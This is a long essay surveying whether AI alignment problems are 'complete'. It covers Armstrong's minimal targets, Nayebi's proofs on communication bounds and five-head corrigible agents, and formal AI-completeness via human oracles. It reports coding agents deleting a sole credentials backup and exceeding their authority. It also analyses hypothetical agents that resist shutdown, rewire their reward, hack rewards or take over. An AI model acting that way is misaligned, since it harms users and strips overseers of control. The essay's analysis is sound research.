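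Coding agents already present a problem like that of the vase. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder that contained a backup file with the only copy of a system's production credentials. Three of them deleted the file. In a separate comparison, the coding agent Claude Code exceeded its authority in none of the runs when the prompt specified what it could touch, and in 17.1 percent when the researchers removed that passage. This fits both halves of Armstrong's view, since a person had to specify what was permitted but could do so for a particular task in one short passage.

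### Whether general alignment can come first

Some researchers hope to first solve how to get a powerful AI to do anything at all safely, and to add human values afterwards. Armstrong later argued against this order, using a test case from Yudkowsky in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, without killing everyone as a side effect.

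Armstrong agrees that an AI that managed this would probably be aligned, but he thinks it would already need human values to do so. Suppose the AI's work shifts the Earth's balance slightly, enough to alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a far smaller change. People don't care about the orbits, but an AI that only minimized physical change might kill everyone to correct them.

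Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that words like "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, but thought very little followed from this. Any superintelligence will know a great deal about human values, as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already did, but that doesn't mean designers must build in all of them. In Shah's view, the AI could act like a well-motivated personal assistant, who lays out the options and asks when a choice is unclear, and guesses only when there is no time to ask.

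Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described an AI that makes tea, avoids anything people would find even borderline unacceptable, and does nothing when in doubt. He expects that an AI could learn prevailing norms by watching a lot of videos. Its designers would have to make it want to follow those norms, which he thinks would take about the same effort however complicated the norms were. If he is right, the AI might need to learn a large part of human values, but people could still specify that part with little effort.

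Armstrong replied that to judge which trade-offs were acceptable, even the tea-making AI would have to know so much about human preferences that little work would remain for full alignment. This is much closer to completeness than his 2019 position, in which "strictly easier" could still mean that a minimal target would save a lot of work.

I find the 2019 version better supported because Byrnes's AI only has to recognize that an action is questionable, and it can then stop or ask. A fully aligned AI has to decide which questionable action is best. But stopping isn't always safe, and Byrnes accepts that people should not let such an AI drive a car or run the electric grid, at least at first.

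Armstrong's argument implies that several minimal targets all require some knowledge of what people consider important. Designers can't leave this part until last, and progress on it should help with all of the targets. This is weaker than completeness, which would also require a way to get from a safe limited AI to a fully aligned one. The overlap between the parts of human values that each target needs could also be small. For example, a low-impact AI has to know about vases, and a corrigible AI has to know what people count as manipulation.

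### What happens to the values left out

The main worry about giving an AI only part of human values is that a powerful optimizer will sacrifice any amount of what its score leaves out for a slight gain in that score. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* has a joke about an AI that has learned only people's taste in colors and plans to fill the universe with paperclips, probably blue ones. Armstrong and Levinstein concede a similar weakness. An AI that had already taken over the world could set all the variables on their list however it wanted, so the list has to prevent the takeover.

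The natural reply is to build an AI that doesn't maximize so hard. The blue paperclips come from a system that maximizes without limit. Armstrong and Levinstein instead cap the score for the task, and Byrnes's AI does nothing when in doubt. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behavior in the situations where it could go rogue. He admits that this doesn't answer every concern. An AI with long-term goals might look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to a forbidden plan that its restrictions allow.

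The part of human values that a limited target needs may also grow as AI becomes more capable. People ignore air currents because they can't foresee their effects. One of Armstrong's critics imagined an AI that wants an apple to fall off a table and works out that it can steer a hurricane to do this by running a fan for a few minutes, so it can't treat air currents as unimportant. Armstrong answered that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that kept the general pattern, such as the same weather six days late.

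Armstrong and Levinstein's own design depends on the AI's ignorance in the same way. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots in it, and this vote decides a very close election. They don't want to count that as high impact because the AI could not have predicted it, but an AI that could predict it would be choosing the winner when it chose what to serve.

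A concept that works in familiar cases can also go wrong in new ones. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the concept "if the AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts". In a world without the AI, this describes low impact well. It looks artificial, but they found no easy way to rule out concepts like it. Armstrong later worked on extending human concepts sensibly to unfamiliar cases, the subject of the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022).

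Asking people what they want doesn't remove the problem either, because they don't always know. Wei Dai gave the example of someone who threatens to create vast amounts of simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources. Users who aren't sure how much they care about simulated suffering are easier to extort, and a deferential AI can't settle the question for them. Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values could prevent some serious harms that an AI merely trying to help its user would not.

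## The view that corrigibility is a smaller problem with its own solution

Armstrong's argument that a minimal target needs only part of human values is informal. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most formal case for a similar view in two papers for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The first proves that agreeing on a very large number of values can take an unmanageable amount of communication. The second describes an AI with five goals and proves that it would be corrigible if it pursued them perfectly.

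If both papers measured the same kind of work, their results would together refute the claim that corrigibility is alignment-complete. Suppose corrigibility took at most a thousand units of work and full value alignment at least a trillion. Solving corrigibility would still leave almost a trillion units to do, so no reduction with a small overhead could exist.

### Alignment as a conversation

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree about M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to each of the D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one. They take turns announcing the score they expect, and each announcement helps the others rule out some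 states.

The conversation succeeds if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores end up within a tolerance ε of each other. The agents may fail with a probability of at most δ. For example, if ε is 0.05, two people and a chatbot judging how harmful an answer is would agree with expected scores of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64.

Nayebi measures the difficulty of alignment by the number of bits that the agents exchange. This measure leaves out computation because Nayebi assumes that the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message correctly. If alignment takes many bits even for them, it should take at least as many for real people and machines. Counting only communication also has the advantage that the lower bounds don't depend on an unproved assumption such as P and NP being different.

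Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating takes at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, ignoring a constant factor. The agents are ideal, but the objectives and beliefs are a worst case.

This bound doesn't contain D. Another one does, though it covers fewer ways of communicating. It applies to agents that first work out a common starting belief, and only if no single bit they exchange can shift the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi thinks realistic agents do update their beliefs gradually like this. They need at least on the order of

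M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. It is 0.5 if one agent would have to move a quarter of its probability from some states to others to match another agent.

The table gives both bounds for an invented case with five objectives, three agents, a tolerance of 1/1,024, about a million states (2²⁰) and ν at 0.5. Each later row changes one of these numbers. Logarithms are base 2, and constant factors are omitted.

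| | Bits needed by any method | Bits needed by gradual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 450 | 23.6 million |
| Tolerance of 1/2,048 | 495 | 23.6 million |
| Six agents | 1,800 | 94.4 million |
| Fifty objectives | 4,500 | 235.9 million |
| Twice as many states | 450 | 47.2 million |

Extra precision adds very few bits to the bound. The number of states matters most because it grows so fast. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. With sixty facts, the bound for gradual methods is about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ bits.

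Agreement is always possible in this model. The agents pass their expected scores around a network that reaches everyone. As long as two of them disagree, someone soon receives a score they didn't expect and can rule out some states. The agents can construct a common starting belief after on the order of N²D messages per objective. They then use a method Scott Aaronson published in 2005 to bring their expected scores together. The whole process takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

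The upper and lower bounds, which Nayebi describes as closely matched, match mainly in how they grow with D. In the starting case, with δ = 0.1, MN²D comes to 47 million messages and the rest of the formula comes to about 29 trillion.

Real agents can't calculate their expectations exactly, so the paper also considers agents that estimate them by drawing samples from each other's beliefs. If the agents differ only about an event with a probability of around e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, they may need on the order of eᴰ samples. With 100 states, that is about 3 × 10⁴³. An event that rare barely changes an average score, so the result matters most for objectives specifically about rare disasters. The model can represent those objectives too.

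The paper's most dramatic example has two agents with limited computing power, one objective and a tolerance of one half. Imitating perfect reasoners even loosely could take them a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. But this is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that other methods would be slow.

Nayebi concludes from this that some reward hacking, where an AI earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are many states, so people should concentrate on supervising the most dangerous ones. Nayebi also concludes that "encoding 'all human values' is inherently intractable", and that designers should settle on a short list of values.

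### Whether there are enough human values

The conclusion about human values also requires an assumption about how many there are, because the general bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. With a million objectives instead of five, the starting case would need 90 million bits, or about 11 megabytes. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only if M is astronomically large. Nayebi gives the example of a separate objective for every state of the world, but doesn't estimate how many objectives human values contain.

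M also depends on how the values are divided up. An AI could combine a million of them into one score between 0 and 1, which would count as a single objective and make the general bound a million times smaller. People would still have to agree on how to weigh the values against each other, and the score would depend on a huge number of states. Most of the communication needed would then come from D, where the lower bound covers only gradual methods of communicating. A large D could mean that corrigibility requires a lot of communication too.

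### Why a single reward isn't enough

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the definition of corrigibility from Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky (2015). A corrigible agent shuts down when asked. It doesn't stop people from pressing its off-switch, and it doesn't press the switch itself or get someone else to do so. Any successors it builds are also corrigible. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal. Some writers use the word more broadly.

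Developers usually train a model on one reward that combines everything they want from it. Nayebi proves that no such reward can make an agent meet all five conditions in every environment, if the agent simply maximizes its total reward over time. The proof uses environments where shutting down gives the agent zero reward forever, and where a rewiring action replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. These environments also contain catastrophic states that the reward mistakenly scores as positive.

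Suppose normal rewards are at most 1 per step, and the agent gives each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the step before. The most it can get without tampering is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Shutting down is worth 0. Rewiring itself to receive 2.1 at every step is worth 21, so the agent does that if it can, and otherwise it resists being shut down. It would also cause a catastrophe if that were the only way to reach a valuable resource.

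This rules out a reward that works in every environment, but a single reward might still work in an environment where the agent can't rewire itself.

### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi instead gives the agent five scores, called heads. The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. B is the most the agent can gain or lose from the task.

| Head | How the agent scores | Weight in the example |
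|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 11 |
| Switch access | 0, minus up to 1 for changing the chance that the off-switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0, minus up to 1 for changing a list of other quantities, compared with doing nothing | 5 |
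| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

The low-impact head is an extension of Turner's attainable utility preservation. The weights (w₁ for deference, down to w₅ for the task) have to decrease down the list and meet three conditions:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₄ > 2B × w₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty above zero. The weights in the table meet these conditions if B is 1 and c is 0.5.

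An agent that acts without approval scores at most −11 + 6 + 1 = −4, by telling the truth, having no impact and doing its task perfectly. An agent that waits for approval scores at least 11 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task. The agent therefore always scores higher by waiting. Similar comparisons show that it also gains by telling the truth and by avoiding impact.

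The main theorem covers a single-round game in which the agent can act, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. An agent that maximizes the weighted total always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids any impact penalty. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. This holds whatever the agent and the human can each observe, and even if the human often responds irrationally.

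The weighted total is still a single number, but it need not contradict the proof that one reward isn't enough. Nayebi explains that the gaps between the weights prevent the agent from trading safety for task reward. The game is also easier than the environments in that proof, since rewiring isn't one of the agent's three moves.

Nayebi calls the result the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in this type of game. Earlier formal work includes Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which presents a safety layer that stops a utility-maximizing agent from resisting changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes.

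A corrigible agent isn't necessarily a useful one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an example of a perfectly corrigible agent whose action is worth −2 to people, while shutting down is worth −1. The human approves every proposal, so the agent takes the worse option. To guarantee people an outcome worth at least zero, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses any action that seems worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. The agent also needs approval for everything it does, so the human has to make this judgment every time.

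### When the heads are imperfect

In practice the agent would have to learn the heads, and both its learning and its planning would be imperfect. For the one-round game, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most C × e, where e is the shortfall from imperfect planning plus four times the largest error in the learned total. C depends on the safety margins that the weights leave. In the example the margins are 3, 5 and 0.5, so C is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/0.5, or about 2.5. If e is 0.01, the agent fails at most about 2.5 percent of the time. The low-impact margin is the smallest and accounts for most of this bound.

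The abstract describes the heads as accurate to within a certain mean-squared error, which is an average. The theorem has a stricter requirement, a limit on the largest error over every possible history of the game. A model can be very accurate on average and badly wrong in one rare situation. According to the first paper, training is likely to miss rare situations when D is large, so the guarantee depends on overcoming the same problem that leads Nayebi to call reward hacking inevitable.

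The guarantee also weakens quickly over several rounds. The proofs, in an extended version titled *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), apply only if the agent cares little about the future. Even in the most favorable case, it must value each round's reward less than a third as much as the previous round's, unless the designers cap its rewards.

The probability of failure still grows in proportion to the errors, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the agent gives each round 0.3 times the weight of the one before, the multiplier is about 73,000 over ten rounds and 12 billion over twenty, before including the other constants. The errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful on a long task.

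The guarantee that people benefit is more limited. With several rounds, it applies only if every safe round achieves the highest possible task score, and even then it allows no error. The one-round version allows some error. With C at 2.5, B at 1 and an average task score of 0.5 when nothing goes wrong, people still benefit as long as e is below about 0.13.

### Checking an arbitrary agent

An attacker might overwrite the five heads, so Nayebi also considers whether anyone could inspect an arbitrary agent and determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this for all agents. For any program P, someone can build an agent that runs P, disables its off-switch if P stops, and does nothing else. A program that could always determine whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also determine whether P ever stops, which would solve the halting problem.

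Giving the checker an oracle for the halting problem doesn't help in general, because the same difficulty arises for agents that can use that oracle. Nayebi applies this argument to several proposals for supervising very capable AIs, including debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge.

Checking a limited number of steps is much easier, because the checker can run the agent many times. Nayebi proves that this can be done quickly and without revealing private data. However, the test in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, so it could pass an agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, even though the definition of safety allows no violations.

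This result does not distinguish corrigibility from full value alignment. The same construction works for almost any behavior, so no program could check every agent for full value alignment either. The result also concerns checking agents that someone else may have built or altered, so designers can avoid the problem by building an agent they can reason about.

### Objections to the order of priority

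One critic of the papers argued that an agent with strictly ordered goals would in practice pursue only the first, because it could nearly always do something to make that goal slightly more secure. Nayebi replied that the four safety heads test just a single step, and that only the task head requires looking far ahead. An agent that waits for approval satisfies the deference head completely and is then free to consider the rest. The critic accepted this but thought it would be hard to train a real AI to be so short-sighted about its safety goals.

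The theorem for several rounds supports the critic's concern. The agent in it maximizes the total of all five heads over time, so it might gain by breaking a rule now to earn more points for obedience later. The proof excludes this by giving future points very little weight, which few people would want in an agent that has to plan a long project.

Strict priority could also prevent useful work in a single round. Low impact ranks above the task, the proof assumes that the agent can always avoid an impact penalty entirely, and most useful tasks change something. Nayebi suggests ignoring changes below a certain threshold, but someone has to set it, and Armstrong thinks no definition of low impact can avoid this kind of judgment.

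Another objection was that none of the heads covers human survival, although dead people can't correct an AI. Nayebi answered that designers could add survival to the list of quantities the low-impact head protects. The critic thought this ranked survival too low. Nayebi replied that survival could go under switch access instead, but that low impact already ranks above the task, and killing everyone would also destroy many other options on the list.

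This works only if the designers choose the weights with it in mind. The low-impact penalty is an average over the list, so with 100 quantities, losing one adds only 0.01 to the penalty before weighting. To outweigh the task when B is 1, the low-impact weight would have to be more than 200 times the task weight. Adding survival also puts a human value into a target that was supposed to need very few.

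### Whether the papers measure the same cost

The first paper counts the bits that agents exchange before they agree. The second assumes accurate heads and puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but doesn't measure what it would take to obtain those heads. In slides for a talk on the second paper, Nayebi divides alignment into getting AI systems to act on people's values and deciding what those values should be, and places the paper in the second part.

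The extended version called the framework "implementable" and listed an existing signal that could stand in for each head, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. But the version published in 2026 says its results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves the methods for learning the heads to future work.

By the first paper's measure, the five heads are easier to align than human values in some respects but perhaps not in others. M is only 5, which makes alignment much easier if human values contain an enormous number of separate objectives. The deference head is especially easy because it depends only on which of three moves the agent makes. But truthfulness depends on whatever the agent talks about, and low impact on whatever it might affect, so their D could be as large as the D for human values. In the worst case, they would be hard to align too.

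Nayebi's answer is to learn the heads well only where mistakes would be dangerous. That seems sensible, but the same shortcut would make full value alignment easier too, so it doesn't by itself make corrigibility the smaller problem.

The papers make a better case that designers can build an agent that defers to people without first writing down what people value. Human overseers supply that knowledge by approving or refusing each proposal. This differs from building an AI that must need no further correction. It also moves some of the work from the designers to the overseers, who have to recognize every proposal that is worse than doing nothing. They may no longer be able to do this if the agent becomes much more capable than they are.

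In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. One critic objected that human values might be very complex yet almost entirely deducible from that text, so designers would only have to give the model a short pointer to what it had already learned. Nayebi replied that the lower bound still applies because the model has to receive the information at some stage. The critic agreed, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to provide than others.

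The figures support the critic, at least for the general bound. At 90 bits per objective, as in the starting case, 10¹⁵ bits would be enough for about 11 trillion objectives. Only a small part of the text is about values, but even a thousandth of it would be enough for 11 billion. Developers pretrain models anyway, so learning about values this way would add little to the work that full value alignment requires beyond corrigibility. The remaining work would be getting the AI to act on the values it had learned about, which Nayebi's bounds don't measure.

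## Attempts to define AI-completeness formally, using humans as oracles

Nayebi's corrigible agent leaves the hardest judgments to the people who approve its proposals, and the proofs don't count the work those people do. Researchers who tried to define "AI-complete" mathematically couldn't leave people out, because the problems they cared about, such as reading a blurred word or holding a conversation, are defined only by what people can do. So they used a person as the oracle.

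### Problems that people can solve and programs can't

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on which university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. Both schools finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) tell this story in *CAPTCHA*. They wanted a test that most people could pass and programs at the time could not. Yahoo already used one of their designs, which asked anyone opening an email account to read a distorted word.

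They wanted the kind of guarantee that cryptographers give. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but cryptographers can prove that anyone who broke a certain code could also factor large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted to prove that any program that passed their test could also solve an AI problem that had defeated researchers. To do so they had to define an AI problem, and their definition has three parts:

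- S, a set of instances, such as pictures of distorted words
- D, a probability distribution that gives the chance of meeting each instance
- f, a function that gives the right answer to each instance

Some fraction of people must be able to answer instances of the problem correctly with probability above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and takes at most τ steps on any instance. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

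Hardness in this sense is partly a matter of opinion, and a problem can stop being hard. Von Ahn and colleagues argued that cryptographers also rely on assumptions that their community merely agrees on. They admitted that their own assumption was more questionable than the assumption that P and NP differ, since many AI researchers expected people to solve every hard AI problem eventually. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80 percent of the time.

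One of their reductions is worth following because it specifies its overhead exactly. Someone picks an image from a collection of N, distorts it and asks for the original. The test is simpler, since a program sees only two pictures at a time and has to decide whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Suppose a program passes this test with a probability of at least η. To find the original, run the program N times, pairing the distorted picture with each image in the collection, and choose at random among the images that it accepts as a match. The choice is right with a probability of at least

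η / (1 + 2N(1 − η))

With 1,000 images, a program that passes the test 99 percent of the time finds the original at least 4.7 percent of the time, and one that passes 99.99 percent of the time finds it at least 83 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.1 percent of the time if every image were equally likely.

The reduction connects only one test to one problem, and von Ahn and colleagues never claimed that other AI problems reduce to either. They asked readers not to inspect their definition of an AI problem "with a philosophical eye", because they weren't trying to capture everything that people call AI.

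### Counting the person's work and the machine's work

Shahaf and Amir wanted to compare AI problems with each other in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007). According to the University of Illinois, Amir thought that researchers had been solving pieces of these problems in isolation and missing the underlying difficulty.

Their model, the human-assisted Turing machine, is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can also ask a person questions. It has separate measures for the person's work and the machine's work, both of which depend on the input size, n.

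Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a printed page into text, needs only a constant amount of human work because the set of characters stays the same however long the text is. A program can group similar shapes and ask a person to name one from each group, so a page and a whole book in the same typeface might both take about 80 questions. The machine's work still grows with the length of the text.

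In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A human-assisted machine can pass by forwarding each of the judge's sentences to the person helping it and sending back the reply. How much it has to send that person depends on their memory. If they forget the conversation, the machine has to resend all of it each time, which for 100 sentences comes to 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 sentences. The table leaves out constant factors.

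| The person consulted | Person's work | Machine's work |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the conversation | n | n |
| Forgets it, but reads a message of any length in one step | n | n² |
| Forgets it, and takes longer to read longer messages | n² | n² |

Shahaf and Amir also described several kinds of human oracle, which Yampolskiy (2012) summarizes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The simplest answers certain yes-or-no questions correctly in a single step. Others take an amount of time that depends on the question, are right only with some probability p, or do better when paid.

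Measuring the computer's work and the human work separately is useful because a reduction can take little computation but a lot of human effort. Anyone who gave both numbers in a claim of alignment-completeness would at least have to state how much human judgment the overhead includes. The numbers are less useful for measuring how hard a problem is for machines alone, because they depend on how good the software is. The n in the first row comes from forwarding every sentence to a person, and a program that could answer "How are you?" by itself would need less help. Similarly, under the 2003 definition, a problem stops being hard once software can solve it.

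*Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later used a similar model to compare existing systems that give part of their work to people.

### Yampolskiy's definitions and proof

Definitions of completeness also need a class of problems. *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz, 2010) distinguished problems that require human-level intelligence from problems at least as hard as all of those. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then followed the structure of NP-completeness more closely. He imagined a function called Human that a programmer could call. It takes a string of text, has people work on it, and returns another string. He defined an AI problem as any problem that this function can solve.

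| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-complete | An AI problem into which a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem | The Turing test |
| AI-hard | A problem to which some AI-complete problem reduces in polynomial time | Programming |
| AI-easy | A problem that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for some AI problem | Sorting a list |

The term "AI-easy" is confusing because it only means no harder than some AI problem. Sorting is AI-easy because a program can do it without consulting the oracle, but the Turing test is AI-easy too.

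Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete has the usual two parts, membership and hardness. Membership holds because passing the test requires human-like answers, which the Human function gives by definition. Hardness holds because any AI problem can be turned into a question on the test. The string that states the problem becomes the question, and the string that answers it becomes the expected answer. This conversion takes almost no time, so an oracle that could pass the test could solve every AI problem.

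Yampolskiy then extended the result through reductions, as Karp had done for NP. The Turing test reduces to question answering, because a program can turn each of the judge's remarks into a question for the oracle and send back the answer. This requires questions that can refer to earlier ones. Without that condition, he thought question answering was already within reach of IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Question answering in turn reduces to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can read the questions aloud.

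### Whether the proof says anything new

The proof follows almost entirely from the definitions. An AI problem is a question in text that people can answer, and passing the Turing test means answering any question in text as a person would. To show hardness, the proof adds only that someone can ask any question in a conversation.

A complete problem for NP is just as easy to find. Each instance consists of a checking program, an input for it and a time limit, and the question is whether any proposed solution would pass the check in time. Every problem in NP can be reduced to this one by using its own checking program. Cook's theorem was interesting because it showed that satisfiability, which doesn't mention programs, is just as hard. The reduction to independent set then extended the result to a problem about party guests.

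Yampolskiy's further reductions are less surprising. Answering any question in context amounts to the Turing test. Speech understanding is hard in his sense because it includes replying to whatever the speaker asks, so perfect transcription alone would not be enough.

A closer counterpart to independent set would be word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding, for example, whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverside or a place to keep money. Yampolskiy lists it as probably AI-complete, along with dreaming and foreign policy, but gives no reduction. One is possible if the task includes very strange sentences:

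"Ann uses 'bank' to mean a riverside if a good reply to the judge starts with a letter from A to M, and a place to keep money otherwise. Ann went to the bank."

Working out which bank Ann visited reveals something about the reply. Five such sentences can identify one character, because they distinguish 32 possibilities. Each new sentence quotes the letters already found, so that all the sentences refer to the same reply. A reply of 200 characters takes about 1,000 sentences, which is a modest overhead.

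This reduction does apply to a problem that looks narrow, but it depends on sentences that nobody would write. A program could interpret "bank" correctly in every newspaper and still fail on every sentence about Ann's trips. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition could exclude such sentences through its distribution D. Yampolskiy's definitions have no distribution, so a problem counts as hard even if only its strangest instances are hard.

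### Why chess is out and programming is only hard

Yampolskiy excludes chess because a position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements. A position can therefore encode at most about 237 bits, or roughly 30 characters of text, which is too little for most questions.

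This rules out converting a question into a single position, but a program with a chess oracle could ask about many positions. Even then, it wouldn't need the oracle in principle, because the number of positions is finite and the program could contain a table with the best move for each. Any problem that reduces to chess can therefore be solved in polynomial time without an oracle. If even one AI problem can't be solved this way, chess isn't AI-complete.

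Programming, in Yampolskiy's sense, means turning a plain description into a program that meets every stated and unstated requirement. A student asked to write a tic-tac-toe game, for instance, knows without being told that the program shouldn't take an hour to move. Programming in this sense is AI-hard because the Turing test reduces to it. For each of the judge's remarks, someone can ask for a program that replies as an average person would.

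He leaves programming out of the class of AI problems because people can't complete every programming assignment. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which was "not known to be an AI-Problem". That was weak evidence even in 2012, since nobody had shown that people couldn't write such a program, and chatbots have since passed at least short versions of the test. A safer example is writing a program that solves the halting problem, which nobody can do. Programming is then AI-hard but outside the class of AI problems, just as the halting problem is NP-hard but outside NP.

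### Which person is the oracle

People differ a great deal in what they can do, so Yampolskiy defines two versions of the function. HumanBest can do anything that any person can do. HumanAverage gives the average decision of all human minds.

The proof fails if its two halves use different people. HumanBest can prove theorems that only a few specialists understand, so proving them is an AI problem. But a machine can pass the Turing test by imitating one ordinary person, who would say they didn't know how to prove them. An oracle that merely passes the test would not solve the theorem problem. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) discusses Turing's remark that a machine in the test "would not attempt to give the right answers to the arithmetic problems". Designers of a superhuman AI would have to deliberately limit its abilities for it to pass.

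The same paper concludes that specifying the limits of human thinking is itself AI-hard, because a machine needs to know those limits to pass the test. This conclusion holds only if the designers already have an AI that can do everything else in the test. A program that can't hold a conversation would still fail, even with a list of things people find difficult.

Yampolskiy's proof works if the judge expects HumanBest, but that is not the test Turing described. Using HumanAverage in both halves is also consistent, but it makes the class of AI problems odd. Translating a Finnish newspaper would not be in the class, because most people can't read Finnish.

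*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the general objection that "human" isn't a well-defined standard. There is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine the abilities of different people and no fixed budget of resources, including equipment. Yampolskiy lets a computer help people only by converting the input and output, for example by playing a video that would otherwise be an unreadable string of digits. With any more help, the person could also solve whatever the computer can, and the class would no longer be about human abilities.

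Another approach is to compare machines with people on each instance of a task. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) requires a human-level system to do at least as well as people on every instance. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not meet this standard if it struggled with certain positions that most players can solve. The paper proves that no system can meet the standard for tasks such as planning and checking programs if it never makes a false claim and people assume that it never does.

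Von Ahn and colleagues handle the question most simply, by including in their definition the fraction of people who must succeed. They note that some tests would exclude color-blind people. Anyone who uses the definition has to choose the fraction and then find out by experiment whether that fraction of people succeeds.

### What polynomial time means for a person

Polynomial time describes how work grows as inputs get longer without limit, but people can only read inputs of limited length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would read about 10.5 billion words. Any question a person could read is shorter than that, so the number of such questions is finite.

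The argument about the chess table also applies here. In principle a program could store the answer to each of these questions in a table, and the theory treats the table's size as a constant, however large it is. Under the definitions as written, every AI problem can then be solved in polynomial time. A reduction could look up the answer to a question and pass on an easy question with the same answer, which a limit on translation time is supposed to prevent. Nearly every AI problem would therefore be AI-complete.

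Complexity theorists ignore the fact that real computers are finite because it is clear what a computer would do with more memory, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a person to follow a trillion-word conversation. Von Ahn and colleagues let people take as long as they like over an AI problem, even if they would have to live for hundreds of years. But a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any algorithm by hand, so every problem a computer can solve, including long multiplication, would count as an AI problem.

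Shahaf and Amir's version, which sets a time limit for each kind of question, avoids both extremes, but someone would still have to find out how long people take and decide how to extend the results beyond anything people can read.

Von Ahn and colleagues avoid the issue by not using growth rates. Cryptographers who worry that someone can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048-bit ones, but reading a distorted word has no comparable size to increase. Test designers can repeat the test instead. If the best program passes 10 percent of the time, requiring it to pass twice in a row reduces this to 1 percent. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition describes particular programs at a particular date, so it is less impressive than a theorem about polynomial time but easier to check.

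The comparison with NP also doesn't show that AI-complete problems are hard. Aaronson points out that if people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, which they can't. He suggests that the things people are uniquely good at, such as writing poetry, might be incomparable with NP-complete problems, meaning that neither kind reduces efficiently to the other. The long failure to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems would then not be evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that writes poems.

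### Machines that consult an AI model

Some of these difficulties disappear if the oracle is a particular AI model. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) proposed Turing machines that consult a set of AI models. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) studies a machine whose oracle draws each answer from a probability distribution, so the answer can be wrong. The paper measures resource use by the number of tokens sent and received, weighted separately.

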